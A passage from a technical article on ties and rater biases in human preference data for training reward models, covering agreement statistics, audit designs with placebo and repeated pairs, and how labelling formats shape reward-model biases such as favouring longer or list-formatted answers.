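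Combining the labels from additional raters by majority vote strengthens a shared tie-breaker, and keeping every individual label avoids this. If each rater independently chooses the longer answer in 75% of ties, the majority of three raters chooses it in 84% of them and the majority of five in 90%. The matching weights in a reward model are 1.10 for individual labels, 1.69 for majorities of three and 2.16 for majorities of five. The effect of majority voting on errors depends on whether raters make them independently. If each rater is wrong on a random 20% of the pairs where the shorter answer is better, the majority of five is wrong on only 6%. If they all lack the same piece of knowledge, the majority is wrong as often as a single rater.

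Clearer instructions can help with AI judges too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports from early experiments that reward models tended to learn surface features such as text format when the training data mixed opposite preferences. Presumably the opposing labels cancelled out on substance, leaving only the features the winners still shared. The AI judge's labels improved when its instructions specified which preference to apply to a pair. But an instruction can also create a new bias. If raters must choose the shorter of two equally helpful answers, the reward model will learn to reward brevity.

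A tie option only helps when raters recognise that they are undecided. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) shows that forced choices mix what people perceive with how they guess, and that adding an "undecided" response lets researchers estimate the two separately. A rater who believes a persuasive falsehood isn't undecided, so she has no reason to choose that response.

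### Where the distinction blurs

Consistent tie-breaking is itself a regular bias, so it may not need a separate name from systematic error. Neither choice is wrong on a tie, but raters don't know exactly which pairs are tied. In the tilt experiment, the response biases were consistent with a shifted threshold, meaning people said "up" unless the evidence for "down" was strong enough. A rater with the same habit about length would choose the longer answer unless the shorter one looked better by some minimum amount. This habit breaks ties, but it also causes systematic errors when the shorter answer is only slightly better.

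The distinction becomes even harder to see once a reward model is trained on the labels. Suppose that in cases A and B, raters also hit the wrong button in 5% of pairs, and all strict pairs have the same gap in quality. Fitting one weight for that gap and one for length gives 3.18 and 0.75 in case A, and 2.08 and 0.87 in case B, so the bonus for length is nearly the same. The raters in case A make no systematic errors, and their only mistakes on strict pairs are slips. The model fitted to their labels still makes systematic errors, because it prefers a longer, worse answer whenever the difference in quality is less than 24% of the gap in the strict pairs (0.75/3.18). In case B, the limit is 42%.

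In finished reward models, such features can outweigh correctness. When Fein and colleagues put an expression of uncertainty in front of correct answers, the accuracy of the five reward models they tested fell by an average of 22.6%. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, undervalued correct but wordy answers to school maths problems and sometimes preferred shorter, incorrect ones. The study examined only finished models, so it doesn't show whether these biases came from ties, rater errors or attempts to correct for length.

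The two cases still differ in what it takes to repair the data. In case A, a developer can remove the bonus for length without overruling any rater on a strict pair, because the raters' judgments of quality are sound. The fitted model then predicts that the better answer will win 95% of the time, with only slips making up the rest. In case B, there are no ties to remove, and deleting the bonus leaves the wrong labels in place. The model then predicts that the better answer will win only 86% of the time, and raising that figure requires someone who can tell which labels are wrong.

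## Estimating how many pairs are ties and what decides them

Developers rarely report how many pairs in a preference dataset are ties, but they often report how often two raters chose the same answer. In the simplest case, the second figure gives the first. Suppose raters toss a mental coin on every tie and always agree on every other pair. If t is the share of ties, two raters agree on a share

A = (1 − t) + t/2 = 1 − t/2

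of all pairs, so t = 2(1 − A). For Anthropic's data, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. The formula turns that into 74% ties.

This is an upper limit on the share of pairs that are ties broken at random, because it assumes that raters always agree on the other pairs. Slips and differences in taste also cause disagreement, so ties may account for less of it. If each rater hits the wrong button in 5% of the other pairs, two raters agree on 90.5% of those, and the estimate falls to 68%. If each rater misjudges 20% of them, it falls to 28%. If each misjudges just under a quarter, the observed agreement rate can be explained without any ties.

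Consistent tie-breaking raises agreement between raters. If the answer with a list wins 90% of ties, two raters both choose it in 81% of ties and both reject it in 1%, so they agree on 82%. A dataset of only such ties would look more reliable than InstructGPT's, for which Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement. A developer who judges data by agreement alone would keep these biased labels and might discard unbiased random ones.

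### Published agreement rates

Agreement hasn't clearly risen since 2020, but the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison. OpenAI's labelers compared summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), crowdworkers compared answers for helpfulness and safety in *Safe RLHF* (2023), and professionals compared work from their own occupations in *GDPval* (2025). Three studies from 2026 cover emotional conversations (*AttuneBench*), simulated service dialogues (*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*) and scientific figures rebuilt as PowerPoint slides (*ReFigBench*).

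| Source | Year | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Labelers with each other | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Labelers with each other | 72.6% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | 2023 | Crowdworkers giving one overall preference | 61.7% |
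| *GDPval* | 2025 | Professionals with each other | 71% |
| *AttuneBench* | 2026 | Three annotators, averaged | 57.6% |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | 2026 | Two annotators per pair | 47.4% counting ties, 65.1% without them |
| *ReFigBench* | 2026 | Annotators who shared 154 pairs | 59.1% |

The professionals in *GDPval* spent an average of over an hour on each comparison and still agreed no more often than the labelers of 2020, so haste alone doesn't explain low agreement. Agreement also depends on the question. When the crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose from 61.7% to 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. Much of the earlier disagreement was presumably about how to weigh helpfulness against safety, which is a matter of taste, but the formula would have counted all of it as ties.

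Some developers report Cohen's kappa instead, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.890 for Nvidia's dataset of 40,476 pairs, using a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. But they calculated it after keeping only the three most similar of each pair's three to five labels and dropping pairs where even those three were far apart. Five coin tosses always include at least three with the same result, so this kind of selection can make raters appear to agree when they don't. Zhang and colleagues kept every label in their study of divided pairs, and got only 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

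Ties in HelpSteer3 also need careful interpretation because its raters had no "equal" option. A pair counts as equal if the three remaining scores average roughly zero, which can happen when raters have slight preferences in opposite directions.

### Relabelling a sample

A better estimate requires new labels. An auditor relabels a sample, has some raters judge the same pairs twice, varies the order of the answers, and mixes in placebo pairs before checking which features predict the raters' choices in close pairs.

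The sample should be random, and the new raters should have an "equal" button and should not see the original labels. With 1,000 pairs, an estimate of 30% ties has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, relabelled 720 pairs from Anthropic's data. They trained 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course and gave each pair to two of them. The annotators reported no preference in 20% of their judgments. The two annotators gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs, counting "no preference" as a verdict, and preferred opposite answers on 19%.

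These figures imply that both annotators chose "none" on about 9% of pairs, that only one did on 22%, and that both preferred the same answer on 50%. If they had been forced to choose and had tossed a coin whenever they had no preference, they would have agreed on about 66% of pairs, close to Anthropic's 63%. The formula would then estimate that 69% of pairs are ties, although at least one annotator saw a tie on only 31%. The formula treats every disagreement as a tie and assumes an equal number of ties on which raters agree by chance, so the 19% of pairs with opposite preferences add the other 38 points.

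The 31% is also uncertain, because raters differ widely in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individual annotators making aesthetic judgments had tie rates from 0% to 25.7%. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged 120 pairs of AI answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a clear winner. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports that two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but contradicted each other only 10% of the time. One rater's "equal" is therefore weak evidence, so it is safer to collect at least three labels per pair and report both how many pairs a majority called equal and how many all raters called equal.

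The format of the question also changes the answers. At a different time, Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same annotators rate each answer individually on a scale from 1 to 5. The preference implied by an annotator's two ratings matched her direct choice in 60% of cases and contradicted it in 12%. In the remaining 28%, she had a preference in one format and none in the other. Agreement between annotators was similar in both formats, so they found no support for the common belief that comparisons produce better data than ratings. Language models that labeled the pairs agreed with each other more than people did, but they agreed poorly with people about how much better the winning answer was.

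Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two annotators' scores were at least three points apart. They conclude that very few pairs remain ambiguous when the format changes, because the ambiguous items in the two formats had an overlap score of 0.25, where 1 would mean the same items. In the comparison format, a gap that large requires opposite preferences, at least one of them strong, so their definition picks out clashes between annotators rather than ties. With two annotators per pair, one mistake can also create or hide a clash. The result shows that clashes are hard to reproduce, but it doesn't establish whether ties are also hard to reproduce.

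### Asking the same rater twice

More raters don't necessarily help identify ties. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes two summaries that received 11 votes each. The 22 voters could have been indifferent, firmly divided or changeable.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no number of anonymous forced choices can separate these cases. An "equal" option reveals how often people have no preference, and repeated labels from the same rater reveal how much of the disagreement is lasting. For the second, they derive a simple formula:

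τ = 2 × (D_different − D_same).

Here D_different is how often two raters disagree, and D_same is how often a rater disagrees with her own earlier choice. τ measures persistent disagreement about a pair. It is 0 when all raters have the same probability of choosing the first answer, and 1 when half of them always choose the first answer and the other half always choose the second.

Suppose that different raters disagree on 37% of pairs, as in Anthropic's comparison, and that a rater shown the same pair again reverses her choice 25% of the time. The average τ is then 0.24, as it would be if 24% of the pairs divided raters into two groups with fixed preferences and the rest caused no lasting disagreement. The repeated judgments also lower the maximum share of pairs that could be ties broken by chance from 74% to 50%, because a coin toss would reverse an earlier choice half the time.

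The formula can't detect ties that each rater always breaks the same way. The proof also assumes that raters without a preference are equally likely to choose either answer. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that unequal odds would make forced choices even harder to interpret. They tested their methods only on simulated data.

Repeat tests on real answers are still small. The one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* covered only 75 comparisons, so its overall figure of 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 points. An audit needs several hundred repeats, done long enough after the first rating that raters don't just remember their choice.

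Ghafouri and colleagues treat repeats as one of several tests for non-attitudes. The idea goes back to Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to those they had given months earlier. A non-attitude differs from a tie because it describes the rater rather than the two answers. A rater who knows nothing about brakes may have no opinion about two answers on the subject, even when one is better.

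They propose four tests of consistency. Raters should respond alike to the same item at different times, to the same content in different words, to the same two answers in the opposite order, and to different items that involve the same value. Few datasets contain the repeats these tests require. Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which they scored how harmful prompts were. They compared the scores each person gave to very similar items and counted a difference of 15 points out of 100 as inconsistent. By that standard, 136 of 683 comparisons in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

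Some of the PluriHarms prompts made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired scores for these differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm and a reworded version at 0. Leaving out the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those reversals would have happened even if the researchers had removed raters at random, because losing a few votes can change a close majority.

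The claim that 57% of the inconsistent repeat scores in PRISM were non-attitudes is less well supported than these counts. The researchers classified the scores partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They labeled all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a reason to care about them. They concede that a very unstable preference could produce the same scores.

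A rater who always picks the bulleted answer would still choose consistently when a pair is repeated later or its answers are shown in the opposite order, which is the bigger gap for someone auditing forced choices.

### Both orders and placebo pairs

Half of the repeated pairs should appear in their original order and half in reverse. Suppose a rater chooses the right-hand answer in 70% of ties, whatever it contains. She will choose the same answer again in 58% of ties (0.7² + 0.3²) when the order stays the same, but in only 42% when it is reversed. A gap like this shows that position decided some of the choices.

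In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, and every repeated pair appeared with the answers in reverse order. This is a tough test of stability, but a rater who gives a different rating the second time might be reacting to position or might just be undecided.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that when the order was random, people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over 60% of the time. Position biases could still cancel out in the human total if some people favor the left answer and others favor the right, so an auditor should count each rater's clicks separately.

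Placebo pairs, with the same content in different wording or layout, show how far to trust the "equal" button. Pairs of identical answers only test attention, and raters in the similarity study gave them the top score in 15 of 16 judgments in one round. The audit also needs some strict pairs with an obvious planted flaw. If raters call a share s of the placebo pairs equal, a share f of the flawed pairs, and a share o of the ordinary sample, the estimated share of ties is

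t = (o − f) / (s − f).

Suppose raters call 20% of the sample pairs and 2% of the flawed pairs equal. If they recognise 60% of the placebo pairs as ties, the estimate is that 31% of the sample pairs are ties. If they recognise only 30%, as the American chip tasters did, the estimate is 64%. The correction is accurate only if raters recognise placebo ties about as often as natural ones, and ties that someone wrote on purpose may be easier to recognise.

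### What decides the close pairs

The auditor can now return to the original labels, but only for pairs that the new raters called equal. A logistic regression on these pairs estimates how much each feature helped an answer win:

ln(P(A wins) / P(B wins)) = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Each d is the difference between A and B in one feature, such as whether they contain a list or how long they are, and b is any advantage A gets from its position. The weights are on the same scale as a reward model's bonuses, so if answers with a list win 70% of otherwise balanced ties, the list has a weight of 0.85. In a regression on the whole dataset, the weight for length would also reflect the wins that longer answers get by being better.

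Divided votes can't replace the relabelling, because they miss many of the ties that matter most, those where raters share a preference for an incidental feature. Five raters who choose at random split three to two on 62.5% of ties. If each has a 90% chance of choosing the list, they split that way on only 8%, and nearly all the other ties look like clear wins for the list. Stated strength of preference isn't a reliable guide either. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that stronger preferences in HelpSteer3 predicted another annotator's choice only 3.65 percentage points better than weaker ones. But that analysis covered only pairs on which the remaining annotators all favored the same answer, so it probably left out many close pairs.

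New raters may also share the old raters' habits. Those who like lists will call some true ties a narrow win for the list, which removes those pairs from the regression. Placebo pairs in which only one answer has a list can reveal this. Conversely, some pairs called equal will differ slightly in quality. If the weight for length is much smaller among pairs that everyone called equal than among pairs that only a majority called equal, some of the weight in the second group was probably a reward for better content.

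A small leaning takes a lot of ties to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 55% leaning at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

tied pairs. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses a similar formula for comparisons between models, and it gives about 1,050 for a 90% chance. A leaning of 55% is worth finding. It corresponds to a bonus of 0.20, which at β = 0.1 would raise the share of lists from 20% to 65% under the formula for the best policy.

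Only ties in which exactly one answer has a list count towards the 780. If 30% of the sample are ties and half of those have a list in only one answer, the auditor has to relabel about 5,200 pairs. Relabeling about 1,300 pairs would be enough to detect a 60% leaning. These figures are for independent labels, so the auditor needs more pairs if a few raters with strong habits supplied most of the labels.

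Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the size of an effect. With 50 judgments the standard error is seven percentage points, too large to distinguish a 55% leaning from none. An auditor would do better to decide in advance on the smallest leaning that would matter. An auditor who tests many features should also look for leanings in one half of the ties and confirm them in the other, because with 23 features, about one will pass a 5% test by chance.

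### Datasets with one label per pair

Many datasets don't allow most of these checks. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website that has collected over 250,000 votes. Visitors enter their own prompts, compare two models' answers and vote without an account. Normally only one person judges each pair, and nobody can ask that person to judge it again. Termignon and colleagues warn that longer, more confident or emoji-filled answers may win votes without containing better information.

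With only one label per pair, an auditor can still check whether one position wins too often, provided that the data record the order of the answers. The auditor can also find which features go with winning across the whole dataset, but not whether those features decided ties or made answers better. A reward model's accuracy on labels it has never seen puts an upper limit on how many labels were random tie-breaks. No model can predict a fair coin toss more than half the time, so if a reward model correctly predicts 75% of these labels, at most half of them can be coin tosses. The limit doesn't cover ties that raters break consistently, since a model can learn to predict them.

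Pairs that a model scores closely are a reasonable place to look for ties. In *ReFigBench*, an automated judge matched people's choices only about half the time when its scores for two figures were less than two points apart, but 87% of the time when they were more than ten apart. This works best with a model that was not trained on the labels being audited, because a reward model that has learned the raters' preference for lists will score some tied answers far apart.

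Correcting labels this way is riskier. In an experiment described in *RLTHF* (2025), researchers reversed every label that a model disagreed with, which was 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% in a dataset of summaries. After the reversal, the win rate of DPO against the starting model rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on Anthropic's data and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries. Many of the reversed labels had probably been wrong. But a tie has no wrong label to correct, and if the model prefers lists, the procedure turns a 70% preference for lists among tied pairs into one close to 100%.

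Auditors can still pay for second labels on a sample, even if the original raters are gone. Some public datasets already include several labels per prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper on the Community Alignment dataset, reports 2,582 prompts with labels from at least ten people each. But when people voted on answers to their own questions, a new rater may not know what they wanted. Someone who planned to print the bicycle advice and take it to the seller had a good reason to prefer the list, but a stranger might well call that pair a tie.

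## Choosing what to ask raters

A developer who is still collecting data can change the question raters answer. For the bicycle pair, the developer could ask raters to name a winner, let them call the answers equal, ask how much better the winner is, or have them score each answer separately. The developer can also give each pair to several people. Many projects combine these options.

| Question | What it records about a near-tie | What it costs | How it fails |
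|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A win for one answer | One judgement, with no record of doubt | Shared habits enter the data as preferences |
| Choice with "equal" | A win or a tie, depending on the rater | Some useful guesses | Raters seldom use the option, or use it to save effort |
| Graded preference | Often "slightly better" | A little more time | Raters use the grades differently, and habit can still pick the winner |
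| Separate ratings | Often two equal scores | Two ratings per pair | Coarse scales hide small differences, and fine scales turn noise into preferences |
| Several raters per pair | A split vote or a narrow majority | Three to five times as many judgements | A shared habit looks like agreement |

### The case for forced choice

People can detect a difference without knowing that they have. For *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), Peirce and Jastrow used an adapted post-office scale to press on a fingertip. In each trial the pressure either rose slightly and fell back, or fell slightly and rose back. The subject had to say which had happened and how confident he was. Zero confidence meant that it "seemed nonsensical to answer at all". The two men were the only subjects, and they got two thirds of their 3,389 zero-confidence answers right. Counting may have helped, because each set of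 25 trials had 12 of one kind and 13 of the other, and Jastrow fell into the habit of keeping count.

An "equal" button discards useful votes if raters sense small differences in helpfulness the same way. A rater might feel she is guessing between two descriptions of a stretched bicycle chain and still pick the clearer one two-thirds of the time.

An "equal" button also lets raters avoid reading carefully. *The Impact of “No Opinion” Response Options on Data Quality* analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. The least educated respondents were among those most likely to choose "no opinion", and offering that option reduced the number of usable answers without improving the quality of the others.

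In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) report similar behaviour in an AI judge and call it laziness. The judge compared pairs of edited images that people had already compared. In the pairs where people had picked a winner, the judge declared a tie nearly 40% of the time when it was allowed to, and it matched their choice 54.9% of the time. When it had to choose, it matched them 83.9% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of forced choice because it counts every tie as a mistake. Tossing a coin for each tie would have raised the match rate to about 74%. But the remaining ten points suggest that the judge's forced guesses were right about three times in four, so it could detect some differences that it had reported as ties.

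Forced choice also makes raters easier to compare, because it doesn't depend on how sure someone wants to be before naming a winner. For this reason, *Are you sure?*, a study of visual tests, calls it the gold standard for measuring what people can perceive. But half of pure guesses are right by luck, so experimenters need about twice as many trials as with yes-or-no questions. With enough data, guesses cancel out if they don't favour any feature.

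People may never be completely undecided. Linares and colleagues compared two explanations of the choices in their tilt experiments, only one of which included a state where people have no idea and guess. The explanation without that state did better for 18 of 19 sets of choices. If it is right, an "equal" vote mainly shows how much evidence a rater demands before she names a winner. However, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana show that both explanations can fit forced choices almost equally well. The comparison penalised the explanation with the undecided state for being more complicated, which may be why it did worse.

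### The case against it

Participants in this experiment can feel only more or less pressure on a fingertip, so a faint sensation probably reflects the pressure they are asked to judge. Two answers about a bicycle differ in layout, length and wording as well as helpfulness, so a rater's faint preference could be a response to any of these. If the rater slightly prefers bullet points, a forced choice records that preference as a judgement of helpfulness.

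Even when two options differ in only one way, guesses may carry little information. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, had 113 people choose between two lines, told them that one was always longer, and paid more for longer lines. In half of the trials, people could also leave the choice to a computer's coin toss. They picked the longer line in 76.2% of the forced trials. When the coin toss was available, they used it in 12.4% of trials and were right in 79.3% of the others. If the coin is right half the time, overall accuracy in these trials was 75.6%, so forcing people to choose barely improved accuracy. The difference implies that people would have guessed right in about 55% of the trials they left to the coin, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points. Despite this uncertainty, these guesses were probably less informative than Peirce and Jastrow's.

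People did not seem to use the coin toss to save effort, either, since they took longer on trials where they chose it than on trials where they picked the wrong line. Raters who earn the same whatever they click might be less conscientious.

The experiment also shows that people may not use an "equal" option even when they can't tell two items apart. The two most similar lines were 240 and 239 pixels long. When forced to choose between them, people did no better than chance, yet they used the coin toss in only 19% of trials with that pair. Each person saw the pair five times with the coin toss available, and only one person used it every time.

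Forced choices can also make people less consistent. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022), people chose between real goods, and some of them could postpone a choice for a small fee. In a supplement, the researchers report that 72% of the people who could postpone never contradicted themselves by choosing one item over another and later doing the reverse, compared with 56% of those who had to choose. Postponing hard choices leaves fewer opportunities for contradiction, which may account for part of the gap.

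When people who like two options equally must pick one, their votes can outnumber those of people with a real preference. In *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, Gerasimou (2021) imagines three residents deciding between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees, and Basel and Cora like both options equally. If everyone must name one option, Basel and Cora may both happen to name the playground, which then wins although nobody prefers it. If people can name both options, the trees win by three votes to two. Gerasimou's experiment also let some participants postpone a choice, which helps distinguish people who like two options equally from people who cannot compare them.

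García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana tested the formats on simulated observers. With the same number of trials, allowing an "undecided" answer gave more accurate estimates of what the observers perceived than forcing a choice did. But the simulated observers reported nearly all of their indecision, which real people often don't do.

An "equal" option helps a reward model more when raters use it for more of the ties. Suppose, as before, that exactly one answer in every pair has a list, lists win 70% of the ties and the better answer wins 95% of the strict pairs, but now only 30% of the pairs are ties. Under forced choice, the reward model gives lists a bonus of 0.58. If raters call 30% of the ties equal, as the American chip tasters did, and the developer drops those pairs, the bonus falls only to 0.51. If they call 60% of the ties equal, it falls to 0.39. Keeping the reported ties and counting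 each as half a win for both answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, lowers the bonus further, to 0.40 when raters report 30% of the ties and 0.22 when they report 60%.

Forced choice therefore suits projects in which most answers differ in substance and raters show no shared preference on placebo pairs. If raters do show one, or if many pairs contain two versions of the same answer, an "equal" option is better despite the votes it loses. The choice is less clear for AI judges. Letting Li and colleagues' judge declare ties lost real information, but a single judge's habits affect every pair it labels.

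Developers can get much of the benefit of both formats by asking a second question. Pollsters sometimes let people say they are neutral and then ask which way they lean. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2012) has a simpler version for forced choice, in which tasters who pick at random can write in the comments that they had no preference. Developers could likewise ask a rater who presses "equal" which answer she would pick if she had to. They would then have her guess and know it was a guess, and pressing "equal" would no longer save her any work.

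### What developers have asked

Few human preference datasets record indifference. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) explains that the label seems to convey no useful information about the two answers. Christiano and colleagues were an early exception and offered raters an "equally good" option.

For Llama 2 (2023), Meta made raters pick a winner and then grade how much better it was. Raters who were unsure still had to pick, but they could give the lowest grade, which also covered winners that were only negligibly better. For Llama 3 (2024), Meta trained only on pairs whose winner was rated "better" or "significantly better" and discarded the rest as too similar. Like OpenAI's removal of reported ties for InstructGPT, this filter misses ties on which raters report a firm preference. It also discards some pairs with small but real differences.

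In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) followed Anthropic and Meta in forcing a choice. Their raters had three grades in each direction, from "slightly better" to "much better", and could also say that neither answer was valid. The researchers left out "equal" so that raters would commit to a choice and look more closely at small differences. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar grades. They dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, in effect treating them as ties.

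The raters had also scored each answer separately. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, they still consistently preferred one answer. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons capture finer differences than ratings. But keeping only the most similar grades can exaggerate agreement, as in HelpSteer3. If every rater had tossed a coin between the two "slightly better" grades, the procedure would have produced a winner in 25% of pairs with three raters, 62.5% of pairs with four, and all pairs with five.

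Separate ratings produce many ties even without a tie option. *IdeaReward* (2026), which tests AI judges of research ideas, reports that judges restricted to whole-number scores often gave both ideas the same score in more than 40% to 60% of pairs. Its own models give decimal scores and almost never tie. Decimal scores will separate equally good ideas as readily as unequal ones, though the paper treats the rarity of ties as an advantage.

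Li and colleagues found that AI judges agreed with people more often when comparing two images than when scoring each separately. One judge's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 60.5% on generated images and from 58.3% to 83.7% on edited images. Ties may explain part of the gain, since an accuracy below 50% suggests that equal scores counted as mistakes. With human annotators, Dsouza and Kovatchev found similar agreement in both formats.

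Recent projects handle close comparisons differently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on pairs where raters called one option "much better", because the "slightly better" verdicts were less stable. *GenArena* makes the judge pick a winner twice, with the images in opposite orders, and records a tie if the choices conflict. This catches choices that depend on position, but not a consistent preference for, say, brighter images.

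An "equal" option is especially useful when several people judge each pair. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that many votes for a tie show shared indifference rather than disagreement. Four "equal" votes and a two–two split both average to zero, but only the "equal" votes are good evidence of a tie.

### Order, tie-breaking rules and more varied answers

Whatever the question, the software should randomise which answer comes first. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the second answer won 41.6% of the pairs and the first won 36.5%. The imbalance was proportionally larger among "slightly better" verdicts, at 18.5% to 14.8%, as you would expect if position sometimes decided close pairs. But Wang and colleagues could not rule out that stronger models had supplied more of the second answers, an explanation that random ordering would have eliminated.

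The order of questions can matter too. ASTM advises against asking tasters anything beyond which sample they prefer, since their first reply may influence the next. The raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored both answers before comparing them, so the correlation of 0.90 between their preferences and the differences between their helpfulness scores may partly reflect a wish to be consistent.

Some instructions tell raters what to do when the answers are equally good. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators comparing models could vote for a tie, but they could also consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting if the answers were otherwise tied. The instructions don't specify whether longer or shorter is better, so each annotator decides by taste. Training on such labels would reward whichever tastes the annotators shared.

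A more specific rule, such as "if equal, prefer the shorter", increases the reward for an incidental feature. Suppose half of the pairs are ties and raters follow the rule in 95% of them. In the strict pairs, they choose the better answer 95% of the time, whatever its length. The fitted bonus for the shorter answer is then 2.21, exactly half the weight of the quality gap in the strict pairs. The reward model therefore scores the shorter answer higher unless the longer one is better by at least half that gap.

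A stated tie-breaker at least lets the developer choose what to reward. If users want shorter answers, the rating standard should include brevity, and two otherwise equal answers of different lengths no longer tie. The developer should still decide how much quality to give up for brevity, since a rule that applies only "if equal" doesn't specify this. A neutral rule would be to choose at random. People are bad at choosing randomly, so a button that triggers a coin toss, as in Duffy and Smith's experiment, would be more reliable.

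Another approach is to collect fewer ties. For Llama 2, Meta took the two answers from different versions of the model and varied the sampling temperature. Pairing models of different quality should help more. Lee found that ties in Chatbot Arena are most common between closely matched models, where the median tie rate is 21.1%. Lee also warns that leaving out ties makes small differences between models look larger.

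But answers that differ more in quality often differ more in style too. Suppose the stronger of two models uses lists in 60% of its answers and the weaker one in 20%. When only one answer in a pair has a list, that answer comes from the stronger model 86% of the time. Answers with lists would win most of these pairs even if no rater cared about lists. Ideally, a developer would sample many answers to each prompt and pick pairs that differ in substance but have a similar length and layout.

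### Spending 10,000 judgements

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 judgements and wants to train a reward model on answers to practical questions like the one about the bicycle. About 30% of the pairs are probably ties, but nobody knows how the raters will break them.

One forced choice on each of 10,000 pairs would give the reward model the most varied data, but about 3,000 of the labels would be on ties, with no way to tell which ones they are or whether they favour lists. Collecting five forced choices on each of 2,000 pairs instead would not expose a habit that all the raters share. A phrase that distinguishes the answers in 1% of pairs would also appear in only 20 pairs instead of 100, making its effect harder to separate from that of everything else in those answers.

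A better plan is to spend 30% of the budget on checks. Every rater sees the answers in random order and chooses A, B or "equal". Raters who choose "equal" then say which answer they would pick if they had to.

| Judgements | Use | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | One rater for each of 7,000 pairs | Training labels, with admitted guesses marked |
| 2,000 | Two more raters for 1,000 of those pairs, picked at random | How many pairs most raters call equal |
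| 400 | Placebo pairs with the same content as a list and as prose | Whether raters lean towards lists, and how often they recognise a tie |
| 200 | Pairs in which one answer has a planted flaw | How often raters call unequal answers equal |
| 400 | The same rater judges a pair again weeks later, half the time in reverse order | How often choices change, and whether position decides them |

Training on 7,000 pairs instead of 10,000 increases the standard errors of the reward model's weights by about 20%, but the 400 placebo judgements give the developer an 80% chance of detecting that raters choose lists 57% of the time. Detecting a similar leaning among ordinary pairs would take thousands of judgements, because most of those pairs either aren't ties or don't differ in layout. However, placebo pairs only test features that the developer has thought of.

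Raters should judge the placebo and flawed pairs first, because the results affect how to use the remaining judgements. If lists win between 45% and 55% of the placebo pairs, roughly what chance would produce, the developer can count the guesses as ordinary votes and use most of the 2,000 extra judgements on new pairs. If lists win 70%, the developer should ignore the guesses and record the pairs where raters guessed as ties.

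A tie option only helps if raters recognise most ties. If they call fewer than a third of the placebo pairs equal, the developer can convert both answers to plain prose before raters see them, so that raters can't favour an answer for using a list. The developer can then train the reward model on the original answers.

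## Fitting a reward model when some pairs are ties

A developer can skip pairs labeled as ties, count each answer as half a winner, use a target somewhere between "equal" and "clearly better", or replace the Bradley–Terry model with one that includes ties as a third outcome. This choice also comes up in datasets whose raters never had an "equal" button. *TODO* reports that GPT-4 gave both answers the same quality score in 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset. In a popular version that keeps one winner and one loser per prompt, 12% of pairs still have equal scores. In one of these pairs, both answers explain that Ninette de Valois was a dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet. Both scored 8.5, but the dataset records one as the winner.

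### Dropping ties or splitting the win

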